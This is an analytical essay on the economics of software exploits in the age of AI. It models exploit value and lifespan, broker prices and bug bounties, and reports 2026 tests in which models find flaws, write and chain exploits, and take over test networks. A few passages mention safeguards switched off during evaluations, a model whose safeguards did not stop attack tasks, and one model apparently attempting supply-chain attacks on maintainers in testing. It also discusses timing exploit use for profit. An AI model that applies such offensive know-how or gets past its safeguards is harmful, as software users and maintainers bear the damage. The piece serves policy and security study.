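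The period over which each team counted duplicates matters even more. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could only observe duplicates for the weeks or months before that, and their percentages are not yearly rates for a flaw that stays open. Within a month of the first report, someone else had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws. If a flaw stayed open for a year and others kept finding it at that pace, *h* would be about 0.9 for Chrome and 1.8 for Android. Those values are probably too high, because the flaws that are easiest to find again tend to be reported again first. But they suggest that a flaw common methods could find might have stayed secret only briefly, even in 2017.

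RAND's estimate, an average of 6.9 years, is the better starting point for how long a well-hidden exploit lasted before AI. Ellis thinks it almost certainly overstates how long exploits last in 2026, though he mistakes the average for a median. Nobody has repeated the study on newer exploits.

### What a shorter life does to value

With *r* = 0.05, RAND's loss rate of 0.145 makes an exploit worth 5.1 times its yearly benefit. If AI-assisted searching cut the average life to, as an illustration, six months (*h* = 2), the exploit would be worth 0.49 times its yearly benefit. That is about a tenth as much, though the exploit would be just as useful to its owner while it worked.

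Whether a short-lived exploit is still worth building depends on its cost. The RAND team estimated about $30,000 of labor for a typical exploit, assuming a month to find the flaw, 22 days to build the exploit and a developer on $150,000 a year. That leaves out equipment and failed searches. To recover $30,000, an exploit with a 6.9-year life needs to bring in about $5,900 a year, while one with a six-month life needs to bring in $61,500 a year. If AI shortened an exploit's life to six months but also cut the building cost to a tenth, the exploit would need to bring in about $6,150 a year, roughly the same as the long-lived one.

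A full exploit chain can lose most of its value while most of the cost of building it remains. Suppose a chain has five links, each with a loss rate of 0.145, and losing any one of them breaks the chain. The chain then has a loss rate of 0.725 and is worth 1.3 times its yearly benefit. If AI tools start to search the software behind just one link, and its loss rate rises to 2, the chain is worth only 0.38 times its yearly benefit. The builder still has to do all the difficult work on the other four links. Keeping spare exploits for the weak link would help, but would add another maintenance cost.

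A short life also changes how an owner should use an exploit. In a simple illustration that ignores any further loss on detection, careful use brings in a benefit of 1 a year and is never detected, while heavy use brings in 2 a year but adds a detection rate of 1 a year.

| Average life without detection | Value of careful use | Value of heavy use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.9 years | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Six months | 0.49 | 0.66 |

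An owner who expects an exploit to last for years has reason to use it sparingly, while one who expects to lose it within months gains more by using it widely at once. Faster rediscovery could therefore make exploits less valuable to their owners while temporarily increasing the number of attacks.

### The half-day

d'Antoine's idea of the half-day amounts to a claim that *h* has risen for popular software while *b* has stayed the same. AI companies have hired many of the best offensive researchers, she argues, and naturally train their models on the most widely used products. An exploit for such a product is already "halfway to n" before anyone has found the flaw. Her advice is to produce and deploy exploits faster, as the comparison of careful and heavy use would suggest.

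Her evidence is a sharp rise in published vulnerabilities, which she concedes is an imperfect guide to the number of useful exploits. More publication shortens the life of secret exploits only if people are finding flaws that others already hold in secret. There is at least one good example. According to Ellis, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite in 2025, and Google's threat analysts separately judged that attackers were preparing to use it.

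The RAND data give a rough idea of the effect of heavy scrutiny. After investigators found malware that exploited flaws in font handling, so many researchers looked for similar flaws that they nearly wiped out the class. But 24 of the exploits in the collection relied on flaws very close in the code to ones that other people had disclosed. By the end of the study, 13 of these exploits were dead and nine were still alive, so other researchers had missed more than a third of the flaws despite having good reason to search that code.

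So the half-day is plausible for software that many people scan with capable models, but how short its life is remains a guess. Ellis adds that finding a flaw sooner doesn't get the patch to users any sooner, so an exploit can still work after it stops being secret. This matters most for short-lived exploits. With *h* = 2, an exploit is initially worth 0.49 times its yearly benefit, but 0.73 times if it keeps a residual value of a quarter of that benefit once patched.

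### Why users of the same model find the same flaws

When two people search the same code with the same model, the model tends to flag the same parts of the program for both of them, because it relies on the same patterns learned in training. If their prompts are also similar, the flaws that one person finds are the ones that the other is most likely to find.

Open-source developers noticed this in the spring of 2026. According to Bachmeyer (2026), *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a public security mailing list, began with a maintainer's suspicion that others would soon find any flaw that a language model had detected. On April 29 Clemens Lang, who works on encryption software at Red Hat, replied that his team was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups using language models. The duplicates arrived during the embargo, when developers keep a reported flaw secret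 while they prepare a fix. Bachmeyer advised treating flaws found this way as already public. Lang gave no count, so his report can't be used to calculate *h*, and it leaves out any attackers who found the same flaws, since they would not have reported them.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and 51 teams each find 10 of them a year. If each team finds a random 10, a particular rival has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw within the year, and the chance that at least one of the 50 rivals finds it is about 39%, which corresponds to an average life of two years for a secret. Now suppose all the teams use the same model, which steers them toward the same 50 flaws. Each team still finds 10 a year, but none finds any of the other 950. Each rival's chance of finding a given flaw among the 50 rises to 20%, and the average life of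 a secret among them falls to about a month.

Correlation therefore makes some secret exploits worthless and helps others keep their value. It also limits what defenders gain from scanning, because a software maker that runs the same model as everyone else will fix only the flaws everyone else would have found.

The strength of the correlation depends on how people use the model. In the Copy Fail case, Lee gave the scanner a hint from his own research about a neglected part of the kernel, and someone using the same tool without that hint might have looked elsewhere. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek warns that people who send generic prompts to the same few public models are all "drawing from one shared brain", but he also reports that different analysis engines examining the same code found sets of flaws that barely overlapped. Vlcek was writing for AISLE, which sells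 such an engine, and he gives no figures for the comparison. Still, one would expect this pattern if the overlap comes from shared methods.

### Do high prices show that discovery is still scarce?

Vlcek's main argument is that if AI had turned the discovery of flaws into a commodity, the new supply would have pushed exploit prices down. Instead, the top offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and then to between $7 million and $9 million. He concludes that AI has made shallow flaws nearly worthless and the flaws it can't find more valuable. AISLE stands to gain from that conclusion because it claims to find flaws that generic prompts miss.

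The offers of $7 million and $9 million are Crowdfense's from 2024, as Ellis notes. They came before the models whose effect Vlcek wants to measure, so they can't show what happened to exploit prices in 2026. His starting point is also doubtful. He writes that brokers paid tens of thousands of dollars for serious exploits a decade ago, but the top offer was already $1.5 million at about that time. He is comparing ordinary payments with advertised maximums, which exaggerates the rise.

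The older prices do support a weaker claim, that exploit chains can stay expensive even when shallow flaws become easy to find, at least when makers are also adding new protections. Makers adopted large-scale automated testing during the 2010s, and the top offers for phone chains rose anyway. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome's open-source base and Firefox, gives a reason. It uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find, and concludes that finding and fixing flaws makes it harder for attackers to find more. Whether language models will follow the same pattern depends on how many of the difficult flaws they can find, which the old prices don't show.

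Vlcek also treats a broker's price as a very conservative estimate of the losses that defenders should expect, because a buyer who pays $9 million must hope to gain more than that. But the price is at most evidence of *b*, the benefit to the buyer, which can differ from the defenders' losses. An agency that reads a diplomat's messages may value them at millions of dollars without causing a financial loss of that size, and a criminal can do far more damage than he earns.

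He and d'Antoine disagree most clearly about phones. She writes that the days of "exquisite, hand-crafted exploits are dead or numbered", while he takes the price of a phone chain as proof that such work is worth more than ever. Both could be partly right if models quickly find some flaws in a phone's software and miss others. A chain made only from the flaws they miss would keep its value, but the seller would have to convince buyers that no model could find any of them.

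Rental prices would help settle the question. The RAND team found that some sellers leased their exploits, typically for about two years. Short-term rent mostly reflects *b*, whereas the purchase price reflects *b / (h + r)*. If purchase prices fell while short-term rents held steady, buyers would probably be expecting exploits to lose their value sooner, as d'Antoine predicts. If rents fell too, exploits or their substitutes would have become easier to get. If both kept rising on contracts signed after the 2026 models appeared, that would supply the evidence missing from Vlcek's price series.

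## What AI has done to the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

The RAND team estimated in 2017 that a typical exploit took about $30,000 of labor, at a time when people did nearly all of the work. There is no comparable estimate for AI. AI companies have published the cost of a few searches, usually counting only the charge for running the model. Several laboratories have also tested which parts of the job a model can finish. The companies sell the models they describe, and they have more reason to publish searches that succeeded than ones that found nothing.

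### A formula for the cost of a finding

Pesoli and colleagues divide a search into stages and count the cost of failures as well as successes. Their main formula is

*cost per confirmed finding = (generation + validation) / (reports × share confirmed)*

Generation is the cost of producing candidate reports. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, so

*generation = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tools*

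In the spring of 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its best models. At those prices, a run with, for example, two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $15, plus the cost of the computers on which the model runs its tests.

Validation is the work of reproducing each suspected flaw and weeding out duplicates:

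*validation = reports × hours per report × hourly wage*

Someone has to check the wrong reports too, so the cost of validating each confirmed finding is the cost of checking one report divided by the share of reports that are genuine. If checking a report costs $200, for example, validation costs $400 per confirmed finding when half the reports are genuine and $2,000 when a tenth are. A model that costs less to run can therefore cost more per confirmed finding if more of its reports are wrong.

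To get the cost of a flaw that attackers could use, Pesoli and colleagues add the cost of assessing its impact and divide by the share of confirmed flaws that prove exploitable. For a finished repair, they add the cost of preparing a patch and the time maintainers spend reviewing and releasing it. Attackers avoid these two repair costs but have to build an exploit.

### Searching the code

Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post published the same day, describes a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a flaw dating from 1998 that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50.

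But nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic's 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If a run costs *c* and has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, the expected cost of finding that flaw is *c/p*. Here *c* averaged less than $20. If only one of the 1,000 runs found the 1998 flaw, the best estimate of *p* is 0.001, and the expected cost of finding that flaw is up to $20,000. Because the estimate of *p* is based on a single success, the true chance could easily be several times higher or lower.

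The $20,000 also paid for the other findings, so it is too high as an average cost per flaw. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per reported finding. Anthropic didn't say how many findings were duplicates, how many were serious or how long people spent checking them, so the share confirmed is unknown and the formula can't be completed.

A similar search of FFmpeg, a library that handles video for most large online services, cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs. Carlini and colleagues mention several important flaws but don't give a total. The one they describe in detail had been in the code for 16 years, and they think it would be hard to exploit.

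In these searches, Anthropic's researchers first had the model rank every file by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the most promising. This kept the copies from reporting the same flaw hundreds of times. The cost therefore depends partly on how people organize the search. Pesoli and colleagues want developers to report that engineering effort separately, because a system tuned to one kind of flaw may do much worse on others.

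The search of Firefox is the best documented, though Anthropic never published what it spent on the model. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 had scanned nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files over two weeks. The model found its first serious flaw after 20 minutes. By the time three Anthropic researchers had checked that flaw and submitted it to Mozilla, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

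### Confirming that a flaw is real

Anthropic eventually sent Mozilla 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 were real bugs, so the yield of about one vulnerability for every five reports does not indicate a high rate of false alarms. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from the search, of which 22 were security flaws. Most of the others were ordinary defects.

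The share confirmed was therefore close to 100% when counting any real misbehavior by the program, but about 20% when counting only security problems. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send all its crashes in bulk without checking each one first. Stricter filtering would have raised the 20% but required Anthropic's staff to do more of the checking.

Pesoli and colleagues use the Firefox counts to estimate what checking the reports might cost. They assume half an hour to two hours per report and a wage of $100 to $250 an hour, which gives $5,600 to $56,000 for 112 reports. They also assume, for illustration, that the model cost $5,000 to $20,000. Putting both ranges into the formula gives about $480 to $3,450 per confirmed vulnerability. Only the counts come from the real search, but the example shows that people's time can easily cost as much as the model.

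Software can now do much of the checking for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. These errors make up a large class of flaws, including many of the worst in browsers and operating systems. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects them while the program runs, so a model can test a suspected flaw and discard it if the tool reports no error. Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives in their FFmpeg search, which they credit to this tool.

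Mozilla had a similar experience. In early trials, it had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read code and point out problems, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a newer system in which the model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw and discards what it can't reproduce. Using this system with Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 flaws that it fixed in a single Firefox release, and it rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

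Mozilla did not say what this work cost, and the model may have accounted for the smaller part of it. More than 100 people contributed code. Engineers also had to connect the search to Mozilla's systems for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping fixes, and Mozilla says another project would have to build its own version of this setup.

Logic flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors. A login page that lets someone in without a password may never crash or touch the wrong memory, so AddressSanitizer has nothing to detect. Confirming the flaw requires knowing what the program was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview is good at inferring this, but concede that they can't validate such findings with nearly the same certainty.

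Models also help to judge how serious a confirmed flaw is. Anthropic hired professional reviewers, who had checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by April 2026. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%, which is close enough for sorting a long queue. Anthropic still had people check every report before sending it out. The software's makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

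### Writing an exploit

Anthropic next tried to have Opus 4.6 exploit the Firefox flaws it had found. The company spent about $4,000 in model charges on several hundred attempts and got two working exploits, at about $2,000 each. The test environment lacked several of the browser's protections, including the sandbox that confines a compromised web page, so the exploits would have failed against an ordinary copy of Firefox. Anthropic concluded in March 2026 that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, and that this gave defenders the advantage.

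That conclusion was out of date a month later, when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview. The model produced working exploits 181 times and made partial progress another 29 times. They didn't publish the cost of the rerun. Even if it had cost $40,000, ten times as much as the first test, each working exploit would have cost only about $220.

The jump from 2 to 181 is in successful attempts, not different flaws. Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports, so the model must have exploited some flaws more than once. The rerun also kept the sandbox and other protections switched off, so it shows a large improvement in one step of a browser attack.

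In another Anthropic test, most of the crashes Mythos Preview caused did not lead to a working exploit. Researchers ran the model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each run for severity, from 1 to 5. The model caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and it took full control of ten programs. Opus 4.6 had taken control of none. Ten successes in about 7,000 runs is a low rate, but it may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which program they break into.

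The same model failed on some harder targets. It found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of them into a working remote exploit, because other protections in the kernel stopped it. It wrote a remote exploit for the operating system FreeBSD after several hours without human help, but the usual protections didn't cover the faulty code. Anthropic employees with no security training asked the model to find and exploit a flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Their employer had ready access to the model and to people who knew how to run it, so outsiders might find this harder.

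By September 2026, one of the main tests of exploit writing could no longer separate the best models. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model one of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far the model gets toward an exploit. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government testers, found in July that the most capable models reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 4, scored 100%, up from 78.5% for the company's previous model, according to Alex Goryachev.

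ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so a perfect score says nothing about finding one. Pesoli and colleagues make this objection to all tests built on known flaws, since being told where to look removes much of the work. The security lab Irregular avoids the problem by testing models on current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, written after the lab worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gives these results:

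| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, of 226 | 34 | 86 |

Astra's successes included a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also exploited a browser flaw, but again with the sandbox off. Irregular says Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than the older model's, assuming the same price per token, but gives no dollar amounts. Both models did better on the challenges labeled hard than on those labeled medium, so the lab's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

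Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an OpenAI test in which Astra took 29 hours to build an exploit. Investigators then discovered that the test version lacked some of the protections in the real product, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In a separate OpenAI test, Astra found new flaws in an operating system and wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user greater privileges on a hardened kernel, all within 12 hours. OpenAI is withholding the products' names while they may remain unpatched. The first test is especially informative because many published results come from targets with protections removed. Dealing with the missing protections increased the time by less than half, but one case doesn't show that this is typical.

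### Assembling a chain

No one has published the cost of building an exploit chain with AI against a fully protected phone or browser. The $2,000 figure is for a single exploit in a test environment without a sandbox, and escaping the sandbox is another link in the chain. Multiplying that figure by five links gives $10,000, compared with broker offers of millions of dollars for a full iPhone chain, but this leaves out the added difficulty of the sandbox. Longer chains are also less reliable. If each of five links works 90% of the time (an illustrative figure), the whole chain works only 59% of the time, which might be too low for a spy agency that wants to avoid notice.

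Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or four Linux flaws to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. They also describe a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped two layers of sandboxing. The human contribution to the browser chains is less clear. The model found and combined the first steps by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the results more serious. One result was a web page that could write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system. Anthropic did not report the cost or the hours of expert help.

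Mozilla's 271 flaws can't be counted as chains either. Many of the reports Mozilla published describe ways out of the sandbox that work only once the attacker has taken over the process inside it. The model was allowed to alter that part of the browser's code to create this starting point. This is a sensible way to search, since a defender wants to fix each layer separately, but a real attacker would first need another exploit to take over that process.

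In earlier years, outside researchers had reported several escapes that used the same weakness in Firefox's design, so Mozilla changed the design instead of continuing to fix them one at a time. The logs of Mozilla's searches show that the models tried that route repeatedly and failed. Carlini and colleagues draw a related distinction between protections that put up a hard barrier and those that only make an attack tedious. A model that can quickly work through tedious steps weakens only the second kind.

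Breaking into a company's network also takes a series of steps, though many of them need only a stolen password or a badly configured machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a weakly defended range of about 20 machines that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports on a harder range, with stronger controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

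Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. This is a better guide to the cost of a success than the OpenBSD figure because the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, leaving no failed runs to count, but the average run may have cost more. The range had no security team watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply to the public version.

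OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level of concern. OpenAI defines this as the ability to build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's tests did include an exploit for a hardened kernel. Irregular's result is still a reason to doubt that Astra can produce the exploit chains for which brokers offer millions.

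### Turning a published patch into an exploit

Starting from a patch skips most of the search, and costs are clearest at this stage. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. For each, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user administrator rights, and more than half of the attempts succeeded.

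The researchers published the costs of two of the exploits. One took half a day and under $1,000, and the other, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and under $2,000. They say a skilled researcher would have needed days to weeks for each. Anthropic didn't publish the cost of the other attempts. As an illustration, if each of the 40 attempts had cost $2,000 and half had worked, each working exploit would have cost $4,000, counting the failed attempts.

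Both exploits need an existing account on the machine and a setting that most hardened systems disable, and they would probably break on a kernel built with different options. The flaws were also more than a year old. In a few other cases the model referred to published exploit write-ups, though the researchers doubt this explains the results. Half a day is still much shorter than the four weeks in which Copy Fail's fix was public but no distribution had shipped it.

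### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best of them performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper at advertised prices:

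| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cyber-range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The per-task prices cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they are weak evidence of what difficult work costs. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, and a cheap run is poor value if it stops halfway. Still, low prices let a user make many more attempts, which helps most when software can check the results.

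Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, was clearly weak at writing complete exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it didn't reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws. It did better at attacking networks, completing the test The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of task.

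If the four-to-seven-month gap held, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, and Kimi K3's failure to complete an exploit suggests that reaching that step could take longer. Closed models are also improving faster. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

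### What still takes an expert

Searching open-source code for memory errors has become cheap, costing hundreds of dollars per reported finding in April 2026. Confirming that those errors are real has also become cheap. Exploiting a single known flaw now costs perhaps a few thousand dollars where the remaining protections are weak. A person with little training can do some of this with the best models.

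Experts still matter most for logic flaws, where someone has to decide what the software should have done, and for exploit chains against hardened targets. Their share of the exploit work shrank quickly during 2026, so the limits of Mythos Preview in April may not apply to December's models.

AI models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at finding and exploiting flaws. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks rose from 51% to 52%, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws in the same set of tests rose from 85% to 100%. Staying hidden matters more to governments than to most criminals, so governments will probably keep paying specialists to help them avoid detection.

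## What software makers pay for bug reports, and what AI did to the system

AI models can now produce candidate bug reports faster than people can check them, and software makers have to check the ones outsiders send. Bug bounties began when good reports were scarce. In 2026 several well-known programs stopped paying, cut their rates or limited how many reports each person could send, though some of the largest rewards went up.

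### What a bounty pays for

A researcher who wants a bounty sends the software maker a description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it. The maker's engineers confirm and fix the flaw, and the maker then decides how much to pay. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, a panel considers the reward only after the fix. Google pays only for the first usable report of a flaw, and pays nothing if its own automated testing finds the same flaw within 48 hours. Apple also pays only for the first complete report, and researchers who publish a flaw before Apple releases a fix lose the reward.

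A researcher who sells a flaw to a broker has to keep quiet about it indefinitely, while one who reports it to the maker can publish the work and take credit once the fix is out. Brokers pay in installments that stop if the flaw is patched, whereas makers pay bounties so that they can patch it. Reporting is also legally safer, especially since both brokers that advertised $20 million are now under US sanctions. Google admits that brokers may pay more, but warns that their customers may use a flaw against activists and dissidents.

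In October 2025 Apple raised its maximum rewards for five kinds of attack:

| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote, with no action by the victim | $1 million | $2 million |
| Remote, with one click by the victim | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless, from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From inside an app to the system's core protections | $150,000 | $500,000 |

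Bonuses can raise Apple's top award from $2 million to more than $5 million. Apple adds 150% for a flaw in test versions of its software that also defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at risk from spyware, and it can add more for exceptional work. Apple said it increased its awards because its devices have become harder to attack and because of the threat from spyware companies. It announced the increases six months before Mythos Preview, so they can't show how the 2026 models affected the value of iPhone exploits.

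Typical payments are much smaller. Apple said it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, or roughly $44,000 each over five years. Google paid more than 700 researchers a record $17.1 million in 2025, an average of under $25,000 each. The total was over 40% higher than in 2024, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, which also covers several invitation-only events. At one, on its cloud services, Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. At another, in Las Vegas, it paid about $4,900 per report.

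### Reporting or selling

Apple offers up to $2 million for reporting an exploit chain that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner, while Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for one in 2024. A researcher who has built such a chain might still be better off reporting it to Apple.

Let *B* be Apple's reward and *a* the chance that Apple accepts the report as valid and first. On the other side, let *s* be the chance that a broker accepts the chain after testing it, *U* the upfront payment and *L* each of two later installments. As in the example of Williams's last contract, *q* is the chance that the exploit survives from one payment date to the next. Finally, *K* is how much money the researcher would give up to avoid the legal risk and the worry about what buyers will do with the exploit. Then

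*value of reporting = aB*

*value of selling = s(U + qL + q²L) − K*

With illustrative values of *a* = 0.8 and *B* = $2 million, reporting is worth $1.6 million. If a broker offers $7 million, half of it upfront, and *s* = 0.6, selling is worth about $4.0 million before subtracting *K* when *q* is 0.95. If AI-assisted searching cuts *q* to 0.5, selling is worth only $2.9 million, and a researcher who would give up more than $1.3 million for a clear conscience and no legal trouble is better off reporting.

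Faster rediscovery also lowers *a*, because someone else may report the flaw first. But that risk ends once the researcher files a report, whereas a broker's installments stay at risk for months. Apple reduces the risk further by accepting part of an exploit chain right away and reassessing the reward if the researcher completes the chain before the fix is released. So for the most expensive exploits, AI probably makes reporting more attractive relative to selling, as long as the software maker maintains its rewards and keeps its program open.

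A company may also want the publicity, since a security firm could hardly advertise a secret sale. In October 2026 Google paid $250,000 to XBOW, which sells AI security testing, for a full exploit chain against Chrome. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that XBOW's researchers built it in six days with an OpenAI model. If five people had worked on it for all six days (an illustrative number), the reward would come to over $8,000 per person per day, not counting model charges or any earlier failures.

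Most people who report bugs don't face this choice. Brokers want working exploits, and few would have any use for a crash that nobody has shown how to exploit.

### The cost of screening

A software maker's review cost per valid report is the cost of one review divided by the share of reports that are valid, as it is for an AI company checking its own model's findings. Suppose a review costs $300. Before paying any reward, the maker spends $1,500 to find each valid report if 20% of reports are valid, and $15,000 if only 2% are.

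The sender doesn't pay for the review. If a report costs $2 to generate with AI and has a 2% chance of earning $500, the sender makes an average of $8 per report and has reason to send hundreds, while the maker spends $300 reviewing each one. Raising the reward to attract better researchers also makes junk reports more profitable. In 2026 makers tried lowering rewards, requiring proof that takes effort to produce, and limiting how many reports each person may send.

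### curl and Nextcloud

The most detailed record comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and most other connected devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, after a year of worsening junk reports (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). He also moved security reports off the bounty platform HackerOne. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

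The volume of reports doubled even without a reward, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16% by April, according to a summary of Stenberg's post. When a reader asked on social media what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts there as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Better tools can't be the whole explanation, because programs elsewhere still received junk. During three weeks in March, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. On April 21 Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, announced that it had discontinued its rewards, then changed the wording to "temporarily suspended" a day later. It blamed a flood of low-quality AI reports and said it hoped to resume once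 it could filter them. Nextcloud's top reward had been $10,000, less than the $15,000 cost of finding one valid report in the 2% example.

Removing the reward may have discouraged people who sent curl reports indiscriminately, while those with better tools continued to report. This isn't a controlled comparison, since curl is unusually well known and finding a flaw in it helps a researcher's reputation.

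Better reports didn't reduce curl's workload. At the illustrative $300 per review, a 15% confirmation rate means review costs $2,000 per confirmed vulnerability, but reports were arriving more than once a day. Stenberg writes in a later post, *The pressure*, that they are arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and take up almost all his working days. On October 26 curl began asking researchers to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg concedes, in *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it, that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws.

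The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid for flaws found in open-source software, also paused payouts, because it had too many real findings. HackerOne said flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause left Node.js, widely used software for running websites, without money for rewards. A better filter might bring back Nextcloud's bounty, but it wouldn't help with a surplus of real flaws.

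### Changes at Google and Apple

In the spring of 2026 Google raised its largest Android rewards and cut its ordinary Chrome rewards. The maximum for taking over a Pixel phone's security chip rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that needs no action by the owner and survives a restart. The base reward for a memory error in Chrome fell to $500, with more for flaws that were easier to reach or exploit. Researchers complained that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. A full chain of exploits against Chrome was still worth up to $250,000, and Google expected to pay out more in total in 2026 than in 2025.

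On October 13 Google partly reversed the Chrome cuts (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). The base reward for memory errors quadrupled to $2,000, and high-impact flaws could earn up to $20,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). In November Google added a $250,000 reward for research that demonstrates full administrative control in its cloud (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*).

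The cost of finding a Chrome flaw can't have quadrupled between spring and October, while the models were improving, so bounty rates are a poor measure of that cost. They better reflect which reports a maker currently wants. Google may have decided that its spring rates were discouraging some reports it wanted as well as those it didn't.

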